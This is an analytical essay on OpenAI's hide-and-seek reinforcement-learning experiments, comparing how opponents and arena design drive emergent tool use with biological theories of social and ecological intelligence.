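Hiders might still learn ramp defense if they could lock boxes but not ramps. In the quadrant world, where they had this limitation, they defended themselves by taking the ramp indoors. The ability to lock ramps, listed in the table's fourth row, is therefore sufficient for ramp defense but not necessary. The quadrant world also suggests why surfing might depend on how the hiders deal with ramps. Seekers can still climb a ramp locked at the edge of the arena, but they have no ramp to climb or box to ride when the ramp and both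 boxes are inside the hiders' room.

Preventing agents from pushing themselves in mid-air would end surfing only under some replacement rules. If agents could push themselves whenever they were touching any surface, a seeker standing on a box could still surf. If they had to be touching the floor, surfing would stop, but climbing a ramp would become harder because an agent would have to get up the slope on momentum alone. The cleanest change would be to make every push act equally and in the opposite direction on whatever the agent is standing on. An agent could then still walk up a ramp, but it could not surf, because its forward push would be cancelled by the backward push on the box. The first four phases, which were all the researchers had originally expected, could happen much as before under that rule, but the last two could not.

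These conclusions apply only to the strategies the agents are known to have used. A game without ramps might still allow a way over the walls that nobody has thought of, as the original game did. Baker and colleagues describe the range of strategies in their arena as "inherently bounded" and think it will probably yield no more than the six phases. That is plausible, because hiders who have time to lock every spare object leave the seekers nothing to move. But the researchers also had good reasons to expect the sequence to end at ramp defense, and the agents found a new strategy after another 270 million games.

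## Is an opponent a social pressure or part of the environment?

Each of the six phases needed a change in the opponents and an affordance in the physical world. The opponents, like the physical world, may count as an ecological pressure rather than a social one, because a system can contain many agents without being social. As Leibo and colleagues point out, early photosynthesizers produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere and so set the conditions for everything that later evolved to breathe it. They had no social relationship with those later organisms. "Multi-agent" means only that several things act or adapt, and that what one does changes what works for another. Biologists use "social" more narrowly, and whether OpenAI's seekers qualify as social affects which account of animal intelligence the experiment can inform.

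### What companions demand

Humphrey's argument is partly about outwitting rivals, but he also proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together." Young apes need years to learn what to eat and how to get it, and they learn much of this from older animals, so Humphrey compared the group to a polytechnic school. Longer schooling means that more generations live together, with dependents to tolerate and scarce food and mates to quarrel over. Each animal gains both by outmaneuvering its companions and by keeping the group intact, but too much outmaneuvering endangers the group.

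Humphrey thought the comparison with chess missed this tension. A good chess player plays only to win, while a social animal partly adopts its partner's goals, a tendency Humphrey called sympathy. The argument therefore applies only to lasting groups and, in practice, to those whose members know one another, since a grudge or a debt means little between strangers.

Later researchers put more weight on particular skills. Dunbar and Shultz say that tactical deception became the defining mark of this "Machiavellian" theory, and that primates with a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) deceive one another and form coalitions more often. But the two researchers also object that the theory is "not of itself intrinsically social." Animals could exploit each other in a casual herd, yet the hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture have neither the cunning nor the large brains that the theory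 would predict. Dunbar and Shultz think the hard part is staying together. For example, an animal that wants to keep feeding has to stop when the others need to rest.

Humphrey set a looser standard for testing the idea. In a postscript to the essay, he proposed a laboratory test of social skill in which the subject can reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that keep changing, partly because of its own behavior. The partner could even be a "social robot" controlled by a computer. Hide-and-seek easily meets this standard, but so would a rabbit's escape from a fox, which suggests that the test applies to opponents that react, not specifically to companions.

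### Where biologists put predators

Biologists usually count predators as part of an animal's ecology. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (2022) calls predation pressure "a key ecological factor," and *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) groups it with habitat complexity, as an alternative to social explanations. Humphrey also treated predators as part of the environment, something an animal has to know about, like termite mounds. After two months of watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, Humphrey judged that they led very simple lives, in part because they had few predators, provided they knew how to avoid them.

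It is odd to class predators as part of the environment, because Humphrey ranked companions above termite mounds on the grounds that companions react, and a leopard reacts too. There is also some evidence that predation favors larger brains. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (2015) cites fossil evidence that hoofed mammal lineages in an arms race with carnivores evolved larger brains than other lineages did. It also cites an analysis of 623 pairs of predator and prey fishes, which found a correlation between the relative brain sizes of predators and their prey. Those are correlations, but the 2022 guppy paper describes a more direct test. Researchers bred guppies for large or small brains and exposed them to predators in a semi-natural setting, where the large-brained females survived longer.

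Dunbar and Shultz make the boundary between social pressure and the environment harder to draw. They argue that primates live in groups mainly to solve an ecological problem, predation, and need large brains to keep those groups together. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) offers some support, using time on the ground as a stand-in for predation risk. Related primates that differed in how much they lived on the ground also tended to differ in relative brain size.

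*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of cephalopods, a mostly solitary group that includes octopuses and squid. Species in shallow water and on the seafloor had larger brains, while measures of sociality showed no such link. A shallow seafloor may offer more food, more hiding places and more predators, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Some cephalopods also eat their own kind. A cannibal is both a predator and a member of the same species, so neither "ecological" nor "social" describes it well, and OpenAI's seekers are similarly hard to classify.

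### Predators, or rivals of one kind?

The seekers act like predators. They hunt by sight, and a hider deals with them only by staying out of view. Hiders and seekers have opposite goals, unlike two ravens that want the same food. Neither side has anything to offer the other, so they have no basis for a bargain or a truce.

The seekers resemble rivals of the hiders' own kind in how they learn. Both teams have the same bodies and actions, except that the seekers have to wait at the start. Humphrey's ratchet depends on adversaries from one breeding community. The two teams normally share one policy network, which is an extreme case of this because every change to the network reaches all the agents at once.

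Dawkins and Krebs's classification of biological arms races can accommodate both resemblances. *Arms races between and within species* (1979) defined an arms race as a runaway escalation in which each side's adaptations provoke counter-adaptations in the other. A race can take place between species or within one and, independently, can be symmetric, if both sides are striving at the same task, or asymmetric, if they are not. Cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use are in an asymmetric race between species. Males competing with other males are in a symmetric race within a species. Queen and worker ants are in an asymmetric race within a species, over how the colony divides its investment among offspring.

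Hide-and-seek resembles the case of queen and worker ants, because its two sides have different tasks but share a "gene pool," which here is a single neural network. Dawkins and Krebs noted that such cases raise special problems. A gene that benefits queens may do harm when a worker carries it. Similarly, an adjustment that makes the network better at seeking could make it worse at hiding. The network receives the agent's team as an input, which lets it behave differently in each role, much as one set of genes can produce both a queen and a worker.

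When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the agents had no common gene pool, so their competition was more like a race between species. These agents also reached all six phases, so the tool use did not depend on opponents being of the same kind, in the sense of sharing a gene pool. It is hard to see how it could have depended on Humphrey's breeding community either.

The arms-race theory also suggests that one side might adapt faster because it has more at stake. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, after a fable by Aesop. In Wiktionary's version, the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. The hiders adapted faster than the seekers, as the principle would predict for prey, but it can't explain the difference because the scoring gives a hider and a seeker equal stakes at every step.

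### Challenges from outside and inside a group

Leibo and colleagues instead divide the problems that drive an autocurriculum by whether they come from outside or inside an *adaptive unit*, which can be anything that evolves or learns, such as a species, a single learning agent or a whole society. An *exogenous challenge* comes from competition with other units at the same level, as when a village competes with a rival herding community. An *endogenous challenge* comes from competition or poor coordination among the parts of one unit, as when villagers let too many animals onto the common pasture.

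Endogenous challenges can form a long series. The village may stop the overgrazing by punishing offenders, but punishment takes effort, and each villager would prefer someone else to do it. If the village hires watchmen, someone has to make sure they do their job. Leibo and colleagues suggest that human institutions grew partly through such sequences, in which the solution to one conflict creates the next.

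The division between exogenous and endogenous pressures does not match the one between ecological and social pressures, because a predator and a rival of the same species are both exogenous to a single animal. Leibo and colleagues explicitly classify Humphrey's theory as exogenous, describing it as a contest in which individuals manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy. That fairly describes Humphrey's ratchet, the escalating contest of wits, but omits the work of holding society together, which is endogenous by their own definition. Hide-and-seek similarly has the escalating contest but very little of the strain within a group.

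### Why rivalry can go in circles

A little arithmetic shows why an exogenous autocurriculum goes in circles in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that a win is worth 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a draw is worth nothing. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the shares of a population that play rock, paper and scissors, the average scores are

$$\text{rock: } s-p \qquad \text{paper: } r-s \qquad \text{scissors: } p-r$$

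When rock makes up 60% of play and paper and scissors 20% each, rock scores 0 on average, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4. Learners therefore move toward paper. Once paper is common, scissors scores best by the same formulas, and later rock does. Dawkins and Krebs likewise listed endless cycling as a possible outcome of an arms race, along with the extinction of one side and a stable state that suits one side or both.

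Returning to an old strategy is a warning sign that learners are going in circles, but dropping one isn't necessarily. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences of human play and later discarded some of them for new variations.

The skills learned over the six phases of hide-and-seek seem to accumulate. The final hiders lock both boxes and ramps and still build a fort, so they should also be able to beat the seekers of earlier phases, at least when they have time to lock everything. Seekers have to climb a ramp before they can surf, so they keep using the older skill, and hiders that stopped guarding their ramps would soon start losing.

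The physical world is part of the reason. Locking a box stops seekers from dragging it away or surfing on it, so one action counters two threats. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules make every move that beats one option lose to another.

### Sorting the parts of the game

The table classifies the main parts of hide-and-seek. It treats a whole team as the adaptive unit, because a single agent has no competing parts and so can't face an endogenous challenge.

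| Part of the game | Closest counterpart in nature | Type of challenge | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing team | Predators or prey in behavior, rivals of one kind in training | Exogenous | Reacts during a game and learns over many games |
| Teammates | Partners with identical interests | Endogenous, from poor coordination only | React during a game and learn over many games |
| Boxes and ramps | Stones, branches and other materials | Neither in themselves | Move when an agent moves them |
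| Walls | Terrain | Neither | Differ between games but stay fixed during each one |

Boxes and ramps are the hardest to classify. A ramp is an ordinary object at the start of a game, but once the hiders lock it at the edge of the arena, it is in a position that an opponent chose. A fort is a physical problem that the seekers' opponents built. Seekers face much of the competition in this form, which is one reason why a count of "social" and "physical" problems in the game would not mean much.

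Teammates are the most social part of the game, but they create few of the demands that primates face in groups. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) lists managing dominance relationships, coordinating activity schedules and making joint decisions about where to forage and sleep. Hiders have to coordinate, for example when they carry boxes to the same building site, but the rules assign the teams, so no agent can choose an ally or change sides. All teammates receive the same reward and effort carries no penalty, so none gains by leaving the work to the others.

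The agents also have no lasting relationships. An agent observes nothing like a face or a name, so it can't hold a grudge against another for letting it down in an earlier game. The agents have no young to teach, and teaching would be pointless anyway because they share a network, so whatever training adds is available to all of them. Deception is the only Machiavellian skill the rules would allow, since a hider could lure a seeker away from a teammate, but none of the six phases depends on it.

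### A predator in a patchy landscape

If the seekers are closer to predators than to companions, research on predators may be a better guide to the game than research on primate groups. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a single prey animal that had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety. The shortest route took 14 moves. The predator, which did not learn, started from a random place and was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

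The researchers gave the prey one of two ways to choose its moves. Habitual prey picked a complete route that had worked before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. Planning prey simulated its possible moves and the predator's replies, chose a move, and planned again after each turn. At the highest setting it simulated 5,000 future states, enough to look about six moves ahead, since four directions over six moves give 4,096 sequences. Both kinds of prey knew the map. The habitual routes came from the planner's successful escapes, so the habitual prey did not start with worse routes.

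Mugan and MacIver then generated 200 habitats, 20 at each of ten levels of clutter. They measured clutter by entropy:

$$H = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of cells that contain an obstacle. Obstacles blocked movement and sight for both animals. Planning was clearly better than habit only at entropies from 0.4 to 0.6, which correspond to obstacles in roughly 8% to 15% of the cells. With less clutter or more, the difference in survival was not statistically significant.

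On open ground, the prey's best option was to run for safety along the edge, and following a stored route worked as well as planning a new one. In dense clutter, the prey had few paths to choose from and could see little. Between these extremes, clusters of obstacles beside open areas let the prey hide, wait behind cover or draw the predator to the wrong side, and which tactic worked depended on where the predator was. Humphrey had reserved the comparison with chess for life among companions, but MacIver applied it to the landscape. "Terra firma becomes a chess board," he said in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020).

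MacIver had earlier proposed that planning became useful when animals moved onto land, where they could see about a hundred times farther than in water. The simulations showed that planning needed long sight to be useful, but that long sight alone was not enough. In the habitats with the greatest variety of escapes, prey that could see at most five cells ahead lost the benefit of planning and did no better than habitual prey with long sight.

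The value of planning thus depended on the predator, the landscape and the prey's vision together. Without a predator, the prey could learn one good route across a familiar map and repeat it. Mugan and MacIver varied the habitat and the prey's eyesight, but every simulation included a predator, so the claim about prey without one rests on reasoning and on earlier research with fixed goals.

Mugan and MacIver's comparison may also exaggerate the value of planning. Their habitual prey didn't change course even when the predator was in view. Many animals, like OpenAI's agents, can respond to what they see at each step without necessarily imagining the future, but Mugan and MacIver didn't test prey of that kind. Some of the advantage they credit to planning could come from reacting to what the prey sees. Either way, flexible behavior helped only in certain landscapes, even though the predator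 was equally capable in all of them.

The study also differs from hide-and-seek in that it has no movable objects and its predator has fixed habits. Such a predator can make clever evasion worthwhile, but the prey has no reason to look for a new method once it has a good one. In hide-and-seek, the seekers kept learning, so a fort that had worked against them eventually stopped working.

### What each label would imply

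If the seekers count as a social pressure, hide-and-seek supports the social account of intelligence, but only the part about outmaneuvering rivals. It has almost no bearing on Humphrey's claim about holding society together, or on Dunbar and Shultz's claim that bonded groups are essential. Even showing that opponents drove nearly all the tool use would not test those ideas.

If the seekers count as predators, then they are as much a part of the ecology as the boxes and ramps. Comparing the two would mean comparing the living and nonliving parts of an environment, which could not settle the dispute between the social and ecological accounts. It would be closer to Mugan and MacIver's question of which landscapes make it useful to plan against an adversary.

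To explain the six phases, it is more useful to distinguish the parts of the world that learn in response to the agent from those that don't. Wadhawan (2013), in *Evolutionary arms races and life*, quotes Dawkins and Krebs on why this matters. A change in climate may push a lineage in one direction, but the next change is as likely to reverse the trend as to continue it. Evolution can keep a consistent direction because the environment of any lineage "includes other evolving lineages." On this view, opponents are part of the environment, but unlike a ramp, they adapt in response to the agent.

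Researchers can test the effects of the opponents' learning and the physical arena separately, without deciding whether a seeker counts as a social pressure or part of the environment. They can simplify the arena while the opponents keep learning, or leave the arena unchanged and stop the opponents from learning.

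## What happens when the physical world changes and the opponents stay?

OpenAI's code makes it easy to change the arena without changing the contest. In *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, the code library that OpenAI released with the experiments, a programmer starts from a base environment, adds boxes, ramps and random walls as separate modules, and then adds rules such as grabbing and locking. Changing a few settings turns the full game into a smaller one with a single room, or into one with food.

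One change to the physical world was accidental. According to Dharna and colleagues, an early build had no boundary, so hiders could run away behind a wall they carried, and they always won. Both teams were still learning, but the contest did not progress until the researchers limited the space.

### Fewer phases in plainer arenas

In the standard game, the walls, objects, starting positions and team sizes vary from game to game (*environment randomization*). Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, trained new agents, and counted how many of the six phases appeared. Agents trained with less variety generally went through fewer phases. In one simplified version, the hiders used boxes as movable shields, much as hiders in the boundless build had used their wall.

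Four of the versions differ only in their walls and team sizes, which makes them easy to compare. Boxes and starting positions were random in all four.

| | Teams of one to three | Teams of one |
|---|---|---|
| Random walls | 6 phases | 6 phases |
| No walls | 4 phases | 2 phases |

Each phase is a response to the one before, so agents that went through four phases got as far as ramp defense, and agents that went through two got as far as building forts.

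Removing the walls costs two phases when team sizes vary and four when a single hider faces a single seeker. Varying the team size adds nothing if there are walls and two phases if there are none. Statisticians call this an *interaction effect*: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is the difference between the two costs of removing the walls:

$$(6-4)-(6-2)=-2$$

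If there were no interaction, this number would be zero. It is negative because the two kinds of variety partly substitute for each other, so an arena that already has one gains less from adding the other. They aren't equally good substitutes. All six phases appeared with walls and no varied teams, but only four appeared with varied teams and no walls.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Baker and colleagues that the strategies are "solely" a result of competition. All four versions had competition, yet the number of phases ranged from two to six. OpenAI worded the claim more carefully in its announcement, crediting "multi-agent competition and the simple dynamics of hide-and-seek." The result fits that wording better, as long as the dynamics include the walls.

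### How far to trust the counts

The apparent interaction between walls and varied teams may be due to a limit on the number of phases. The poorest version has two phases. Adding only walls brings four more, and adding only varied teams brings two more, so if the gains added up, the richest version would reach eight. But nobody has seen more than six in this game, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the arena allows more. Varied teams might therefore help just as much in an arena with walls without raising the count. The help might show up in speed instead. If agents in varied teams reached surf defense in far fewer games than agents playing one against one, team size would matter with walls too.

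The scale also effectively has only three levels: the seekers never get into the forts, they get in with ramps, or they get in by surfing. All four counts are even, and every even-numbered phase is a defense by the hiders. In the standard game, the hiders needed far fewer games to answer each discovery than the seekers had needed to make it, so a run is more likely to stall before a seeker discovery than before a hider defense. On the three-level scale, removing the walls leaves the seekers with one fewer discovery when teams vary and two fewer when they don't. The interaction remains, but it is now a difference of only one discovery.

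A count of lost phases also treats losing phases 5 and 6 the same as losing phases 3 and 4, even though the strategy in phases 5 and 6 is much harder to find. It took hundreds of millions of games to emerge even in the full arena.

Baker and colleagues used the same batch size, the amount of experience behind each adjustment, in every version. That makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the counts might differ at another batch size. Agents trained on small batches had failed to reach ramp defense even in the full arena, so agents in a plain arena might simply need a larger batch to get as far. A constant batch size also doesn't mean a constant number of games. If all team sizes from one to three are equally likely, an average game has four agents, while a game of one against one has two, so it takes twice as many one-against-one games to fill the same batch.

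Finally, every version has a learning opponent. The comparison can show that the same kind of contest leads to different places in different worlds, but it can't show what walls would do for an agent with nobody to hide from. Team size is not a dial for competition, because a second hider is also a helper, and a second seeker is another pair of eyes. (How much of the growth to credit to each cause is a harder question than the table can answer.)

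### Why walls might matter

A likely explanation is that walls are ready-made parts of a fort. One shelter that Baker and colleagues traced from above consists of two boxes and a wall, and another, out in the open, consists of three boxes. A room with one door may need only a single box. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untrained hider has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting each box into the right place and locking it before the seekers can move. It would then complete the one-box shelter in 1 game out of 20, the two-box shelter in 1 out of 400 and the three-box shelter in 1 out of 8,000. Whatever the real numbers are, the chance of success falls steeply with every extra box.

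Extra hiders would help for the same reason. Teams of two and three locked more boxes during preparation than a lone hider did, so they had a better chance of finishing in time in an arena without walls. This would explain why varied teams partly made up for the missing walls.

However, the lone hiders in the arena without walls did learn to build forts, and only the seekers got no further. The explanation therefore works only if the hiders' difficulties also held back the seekers. This could happen if fewer games ended with a closed fort. If a lone hider on open ground often runs out of time, a seeker can win many games by walking in through the gap and has little to gain from a ramp. Suppose a seeker climbs in by luck in one of every 10,000 games with a closed fort. Over 100 million games, that makes 8,000 climbs if 80% of games have a closed fort, but only 1,000 if 10% do. Seekers have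 to learn from these climbs amid everything else that happens in training, and an eighth as many may be too few.

Walls may also help the seekers directly, because seekers can use a ramp to get over any of them. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* provides weak evidence for this. Its training program starts many games from the situations where agents still have the most to learn. While the seeker was learning to use the ramp, the program mostly picked situations in which the seeker was already close to a wall, and an open floor has no walls until a hider builds them.

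Another possibility is that variety mattered more than the walls themselves. The four versions have either random walls or no walls, and none has walls that stay in the same place, so removing the walls removed both the building material and the constant change of layout. With random walls, a few arenas will happen to have a tiny room with one door and a box beside it, and agents can learn from those games first.

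Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would train agents in an arena whose walls are in the same place every game. If the agents still reach all six phases, the walls matter as building material. If they don't, variety in the walls' layout matters too. The second would start some games on an open floor with a finished fort around the hider. If lone seekers then learn to use ramps, a shortage of forts to climb into had held them back.

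### The quadrant world

The quadrant world is a small arena, 6 meters across, where hiders take the ramp indoors. A game there lasts 80 steps instead of 240. The room in its corner has one or two doors in varying positions. In the two-against-two version that Kanitscheider and Edwards describe, both boxes start inside the room, while the agents and the ramp start in random positions.

Most of the fort is already built in this world, so the hiders only have to close the doors. The agents go through four phases, starting with chasing and ending with ramp defense.

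The same number of phases means something different here than in the arena without walls. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* points out that the best play for both sides is known in the version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents converge on a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. A seeker facing a blocked door with the ramp on the other side has no better move, so there is no further phase for the agents to reach after phase 4.

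The full arena without walls, by contrast, had the ramps, loose boxes and hiders in forts that surfing requires. Either the seekers failed to discover surfing or they found too few occasions when it helped. So an arena can limit growth either by offering no better strategy or by making the next one too hard to discover by chance. We can't tell which has happened from the phase count alone, so someone has to work through the rules.

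### Where the objects start

Kanitscheider and Edwards made a much smaller change than altering the walls. They compared several ways of choosing where the ramp and the two boxes start, and kept the objects, the rules and the learning opponents the same throughout. For these comparisons, they enlarged the quadrant world from 6 to 9 meters across, with 2.25 times the floor area, and doubled the length of a game to 160 steps so that agents had time to cross it.

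In the baseline, the starting places were random. In the other conditions a *teacher*, a second learning program, saw a map with the doors and the agents on it and chose where to put the ramp and boxes. The teacher earned its own reward for finding layouts from which the agents still had something to learn. The researchers tried three signs of this:

- **Prediction error:** the gap between the score the critic predicted and its later estimate based on what happened.
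- **Value disagreement:** the gap between the predictions of two critics that started training with different random numbers.
- **Policy disagreement:** the difference between the agents' policy and a second policy trained to imitate it.

| Rule for choosing the starting places | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defense |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 25% |
| Policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
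| Value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Prediction error | 100% | 100% |

With at least eight runs in each condition, the gap between 25% and 100% is too large to be explained by chance. The hiders faced seekers that kept learning in every run, but in most baseline runs they never learned to keep the ramp from the seekers. Placing two boxes and a ramp in more instructive positions was enough for the hiders to learn this in every run.

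The teachers that tracked the critics may have done better because a new skill changes the expected score in most situations at once. It changes the agents' actions only at a few decisive moments, such as when a seeker picks up the ramp, so a teacher that tracks actions gets less information. Kanitscheider and Edwards offer this as an informal observation. They also found that a teacher did much worse when it chose the agents' starting places as well. They suspect that randomizing part of the layout keeps the teacher from choosing too narrow a set of games.

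A small example in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* shows why starting positions can matter so much. Two players play up to $n$ rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player earns a point only by winning every round, and the game stops as soon as that player loses or draws. If both players choose at random, the chance of a reward is

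$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

For ten rounds, that is one game in 59,049. If a learner always starts at round one, the number of games it needs grows like $3^n$. But if training can start at the last round, the learner wins a third of the time and soon learns what that round is worth. Training can then start one round earlier, and so on, so the number of games needed grows only in proportion to $n$.

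Climbing into a fort has the same structure, because the score changes only after the last of several steps. If a ramp happens to start against the right wall, the seeker can skip the first few steps. Random starting positions occasionally produce such games, and a good teacher produces them more often.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the physical world perfectly, because the teacher chose each layout based on what the agents had yet to learn. The world therefore adapted to the agents somewhat as an opponent does, which added a designed curriculum to the autocurriculum. The experiment still shows that competition alone didn't reliably produce tool use in this arena, and that it did so reliably when agents had help with the physical side of the problem.

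The baseline runs are also a reason for caution about the phase counts from the full arena. If only a quarter of runs reach ramp defense, a single run will miss it 75% of the time, and three runs will all miss it 42% of the time (0.75³). Results in the enlarged quadrant world may depend unusually heavily on luck. But unless the plainer versions of the full arena were much more predictable, a difference of two phases between them could come partly from chance.

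### Is a bigger world a richer one?

A larger arena made the agents' task harder in hide-and-seek. Kanitscheider and Edwards expected this when they enlarged the quadrant world, because a seeker moving at random is less likely to bring the ramp to a useful spot in a larger space. The larger play area in the replication by Mei and colleagues may have slowed learning for the same reason.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, found the opposite in a simulation of evolving agents. The agents live on a grid of land and water and have no score. They must collect water, energy and biomass to stay alive, and an agent with enough saved can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its neural network. They can also kill one another and eat what the victim was carrying. The worlds ranged from 64 by 64 cells to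 1,024 by 1,024, which is 256 times the area, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

Some behaviors appeared only in sufficiently large worlds and populations, and others appeared more reliably there. For instance, agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland for resources and then return to water, but they did so less consistently in small worlds. Agents without a compass were much worse at these trips, so the agents' bodies mattered as well as the landscape. Agents that could see evolved to forage and attack better than agents that couldn't, again more reliably at large scales.

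The two results are compatible, because Bejjani and colleagues increased the starting population in proportion to the area. A world with 256 times the area began with 256 times as many agents, and so had far more mutated networks at any moment. In hide-and-seek, the number of agents stayed the same when the floor grew, so each game had more empty space. The longer distances, the additional competitors or the additional mutations may have helped in the evolving worlds. Running the largest map with a small population, and a small map with as many agents as it can hold, would begin to separate these explanations. The comparison of walls and team sizes in hide-and-seek is much smaller, but it has the advantage of changing one factor at a time.

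### Longer boxes and stricter locks

The shape of a box can determine whether a strategy is practical. Suppose hiders want to enclose a square of open floor 2 meters on a side. The perimeter is 8 meters, so they need eight boxes if each is 1 meter long and four if each is 2 meters long. A lone hider with 96 steps of preparation has 12 steps per box with the short boxes and 24 with the long ones. The full game has between three and nine boxes. If every number in that range is equally likely, only two games in seven have enough boxes to build the enclosure from short ones, while six in seven have enough to build it from long ones.

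Elongated boxes should therefore matter most on open ground, where there are no walls to build against, and least in a room with a narrow door. How much the lack of walls limits building also depends on the boxes available. An arena with no walls but plenty of long boxes may be easier to build in than one with a few badly placed walls and only cubes.

Changing who can release a lock could change how quickly a team of hiders learns. In the standard game, any member of the team that locked an object can release it. With individual locks, only the agent that locked it could. The two rules are identical for a lone hider. Early in training, agents press every control mostly at random. Suppose that each of three hiders near a box has a 1% chance per step of releasing it by accident. Under team locks, the box stays locked for 50 steps with a probability of 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Under individual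 locks, only one hider can release the box, and the probability rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Forts would last longer, so the hiders would have more chances to learn that forts are worth building.

Individual locks make clumsy teams safer, but this advantage might reverse later in training, when the hiders are more skilled. A skilled hider could not move a box that a teammate had locked in the wrong place, and would have to wait for the teammate or build around the mistake. Both figures and the reversal are inferred from the rules rather than observed in a training run, and they assume that the hiders' accidents are independent.

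Locks also make the "physical" side of this game partly a set of social rules. A lock can make a box immovable for one team but movable for the other, which no property of a real box does. When researchers change the setting for who can open a lock, they change both what agents can do with the object and how much the agents depend on one another.

### Adding food

Baker and colleagues also tried three games that added an ecological goal by putting food in the arena. The seekers remained, so these games test what such a goal adds to a contest.

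In the simplest version, the food was fixed. Hiders who can build their fort around the food can eat and hide in the same place, which makes the two pressures easy to combine. The food affects where they build but doesn't require a new kind of structure.

Food that respawned was a harder case. The hiders enclosed the region where it could reappear if that region was small, but ignored the food and hid if the region was larger.

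Geometry largely explains the switch. Fencing in a square region twice as wide takes twice as many boxes, but the preparation time stays the same, so beyond a certain size the hiders can't finish. They could still leave the fort to eat, but each step in view would lower every hider's score by two points. If food adds to the usual score, a hider must collect more than two points of it per exposed step to gain from leaving, even ignoring its teammates' losses.

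The respawning food therefore shaped behavior only where the hiders could fit it into their defense. The same food had a strong effect in one layout and almost none in another, because the threat from the seekers determined how risky it was to reach. This is some evidence against treating ecological and social demands as separate influences whose effects add up. The outcome still depends on the relative size of the two rewards, so a sufficiently valuable meal should eventually draw the hiders out despite the seekers.

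In the food protection game, the hiders trapped the seekers, although the designers had expected them to build one large fort around the food. Either barrier would keep the seekers from the food, but trapping the seekers probably took less wall. Suppose the food lies in a square 4 meters on a side, with a perimeter of 16 meters, and a cage 1.5 meters on a side can hold a seeker. One cage takes 6 meters of wall and two take 12, both less than the fort, but three separate cages take 18. Seekers are also easy to build around while they are frozen, and the hiders' head start presumably gave them time to do it.

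The designers chose the goal with a particular structure in mind, but the agents met it without that structure. Adding food did change the hiders' behavior, but how it changed depended on how hard walls were to build, the number of seekers and the head start. Adding food may also have made new strategies less likely to develop. A seeker that begins each game shut in by locked boxes, with no ramp in reach, has little chance of discovering a counter-strategy, much like a seeker chasing a hider across an endless floor.

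## Can agents learn the same tool use without a learning opponent?

In all these variations on hide-and-seek, the researchers changed the walls, the food or the starting positions while the opponents kept learning. Baker and colleagues came closest to removing the opponents in a comparison with *intrinsic motivation*, in which an agent earns reward for reaching new or hard-to-predict situations instead of for an outside goal. These agents could push boxes around but had no opponents.

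### Rewarding novelty

The simplest form of intrinsic motivation is *count-based exploration*. The program counts how often the agent has been in each situation. If the agent has now been in situation $S$ a total of $N(S)$ times, it receives

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

The agent receives a reward of 0.1 the first time it visits a situation, 0.05 the fourth time and 0.01 the hundredth. Because the reward shrinks with repeated visits, the agent has a reason to look for less familiar situations, which creates a kind of curriculum without any competition.

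The results depend heavily on what counts as the same situation. Baker and colleagues tried three ways of describing a situation, dividing every measurement into 30 bins. The simplest description contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 possible situations for a single box. Another added the boxes' rotation and velocity. If those add three numbers per box, a single box has 30⁵ possible situations, or about 24 million. The richest description contained everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe, and the experiments with it used one to three agents instead of one.

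With the simplest description, the agents learned to navigate the arena and kept moving the boxes. With richer descriptions, they moved less and moved the boxes much less.

A likely reason is that a rich description makes novelty too easy to find. Suppose an agent spends 240 steps without touching the only box. If the description covers only the box's position, the situation never changes, so the reward shrinks with each step and totals about 3. An agent that pushed the box into a new bin at every step would earn 24. But if the description includes the agent's own position and range-sensor readings, the agent can create new situations by wandering or turning on the spot, and earn nearly 24 while ignoring the box.

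Baker and colleagues also tried *random network distillation*, a method designed for rich observations. One neural network has random settings that never change, and a second learns to predict the first one's output in the situations the agent visits. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar situations, so it can serve as the reward without any counting. With the full description, the method worked only slightly better than counting.

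The researchers concluded that count-based exploration in a complex world needs a person to pick out the interesting measurements, while self-play "does not need this degree of supervision." That is fair but incomplete, because people made choices for hide-and-seek too. They made hiders lose points for being seen, gave them a head start and stopped seekers from opening their locks, which together made a shelter valuable. An agent rewarded for reaching new situations gets no more for putting a ramp against a wall than for putting it a meter away. Locking a box even lowers the agent's future reward, because a locked box can't be moved to a new position.

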